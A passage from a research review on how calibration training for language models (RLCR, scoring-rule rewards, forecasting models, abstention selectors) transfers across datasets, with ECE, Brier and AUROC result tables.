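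A good ECE on one new dataset can be misleading. A separate classifier trained on the same HotpotQA questions had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, far better than RLCR's, but 0.63 on GSM8K. Its average confidence was probably below 20% on both, which happened to be close to the actual accuracy on SimpleQA, the harder dataset.

Most of RLCR's gain in calibration seems to come from the reward. Its models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, but leaving out that analysis raised ECE on the new datasets only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the model trained only for accuracy to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

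Transfer to obscure facts was weaker when the training questions were mathematics problems. After this training, RLCR had an ECE of 0.54 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.84 for accuracy-only training. Its AUROC was only 0.52, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE must come from lower confidence on all questions.

### Why the model may learn only a new average

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar result even within mathematics. When they trained the newer Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

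Their explanation is that a reward can act only on numbers the model writes. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other recent models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. If a model writes "20%" once in a thousand attempts, training can rarely reward that number. The model instead shifts between a few high values it already uses until its average confidence is about right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that, even after calibration training, stated confidences cluster at a few values, which models give for both right and wrong answers.

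Wang and colleagues' remedy is to do a round of ordinary supervised training before reinforcement learning, using examples that span the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. For a question the model gets right 30% of the time, the targets are 65% for right answers and 15% for wrong ones, which average 30% over all its answers. They report better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks, including some outside mathematics.

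The problem isn't universal. Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, and its AUROC on other datasets rose from 0.59 to 0.71. The training questions may explain the difference, since some had missing paragraphs, which give a model a visible reason to be unsure.

### Training on the outcomes of real events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five scoring rules as rewards. They used 8,041 yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, 7,076 to train GPT-OSS-120B and 965 to test it. Each prompt included news from before the forecast date.

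| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each gain into three parts, which were less bias in the average forecast, less random noise and more information about outcomes. With the log reward, the reduction in bias accounted for about 60% of the gain and the added information for 13%. With the Brier reward, the added information accounted for 37%. Averaged over three training runs each, the log reward gave a lower ECE than the Brier reward (0.043 against 0.066) but the same AUROC.

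The test questions come from the same process as the training questions, and almost the same share of events happened in both sets (28.5% and 27.0%). The experiment shows that training can improve calibration on future events, but it hardly tests whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested whether calibration carries over to tasks less similar to the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 52,183 questions generated from news articles, plus about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, to produce a model called OpenForecaster. The news questions are open-ended, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister.

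Forecasting exposed a weakness in RLCR's reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns only 0.01 on average, so the reward gives almost no incentive to guess. The model trained with it answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added an extra point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

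On 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets, OpenForecaster's probabilities scored better than those of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Scores declined month by month, but OpenForecaster stayed ahead of the model it was trained from.

Chandak and colleagues also report better calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, all without retrieval. This is the main evidence that training on future events helps with questions about existing knowledge. But lowering confidence on every question would also reduce calibration error wherever the original model was overconfident, so the result doesn't show that OpenForecaster's confidence became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

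Two other results in the paper are evidence against a fully general sense of uncertainty. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, although both kinds of question concern future events. OpenForecaster's measured inconsistency when asked about an event and its opposite also rose by 46%, even though most other kinds of inconsistency fell.

### Deciding which answers to release

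Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested transfer between similar question sets. They trained a selector, a modified copy of Qwen3-14B, to predict whether the original model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions were right. They calibrated the selector on 500 more, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. They compared it with the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

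| Test | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, selector | Brier score, P(True) | Brier score, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| NQ-Open | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.237 | 0.172 |

The selector's ability to rank answers carried over well, but its probabilities became too high. When it released only answers it rated more than 85% likely to be correct, 89% were right on TriviaQA and 66% on NQ-Open. With error penalties matched to the thresholds, the system scored lower than one that never answered.

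Strict grading explains some of this. In a partial check of 75 NQ-Open responses, 19 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades brought the score close to zero but not clearly above it. Terven and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to abstain, but the results were inconclusive.

### Direction and distance

The next table classifies the main results by how much the test questions differed from the training questions, and whether they were more or less familiar.

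| Training → test | Direction | Distance | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia → arithmetic, code and LAMBADA (Kadavath) | Familiar to familiar | Far | Some ranking, poor calibration |
| Addition and subtraction → other arithmetic (Lin) | Familiar to familiar | Near | Some ranking, uneven calibration |
| Questions with text → trivia (Damani) | Familiar to familiar | Medium | Ranking and calibration |
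| Questions with text → obscure facts (Damani) | Familiar to rare | Medium | Weak ranking, lower confidence |
| Mathematics → obscure facts (Damani) | Familiar to rare | Far | Lower confidence only |
| Trivia → other factual questions (Terven) | Familiar to familiar | Near | Ranking, but not calibration |
| News events → similar news events (Turtel) | Future to future | Very near | Calibration and a little ranking |
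| News events → exams and obscure facts (Chandak) | Future to familiar and rare | Far | Better calibration |

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that confidence signals read from a model's activations transferred between datasets with similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Training on several datasets may help confidence estimates carry over. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a confidence estimator trained on seven datasets and applied to GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best estimator trained on GAIA itself.

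Almost all the direct evidence on whether calibration training carries over from familiar to unfamiliar questions comes from SimpleQA. ECE is easy to improve on SimpleQA because accuracy is so low that almost any reduction in confidence helps. None of these experiments includes questions about invented names or facts that have changed since training.

Calibration on facts that have changed may be especially hard to improve this way. RLCR's training on HotpotQA rewards lower confidence when evidence is missing, but a model has usually learned plenty of evidence for an outdated answer.
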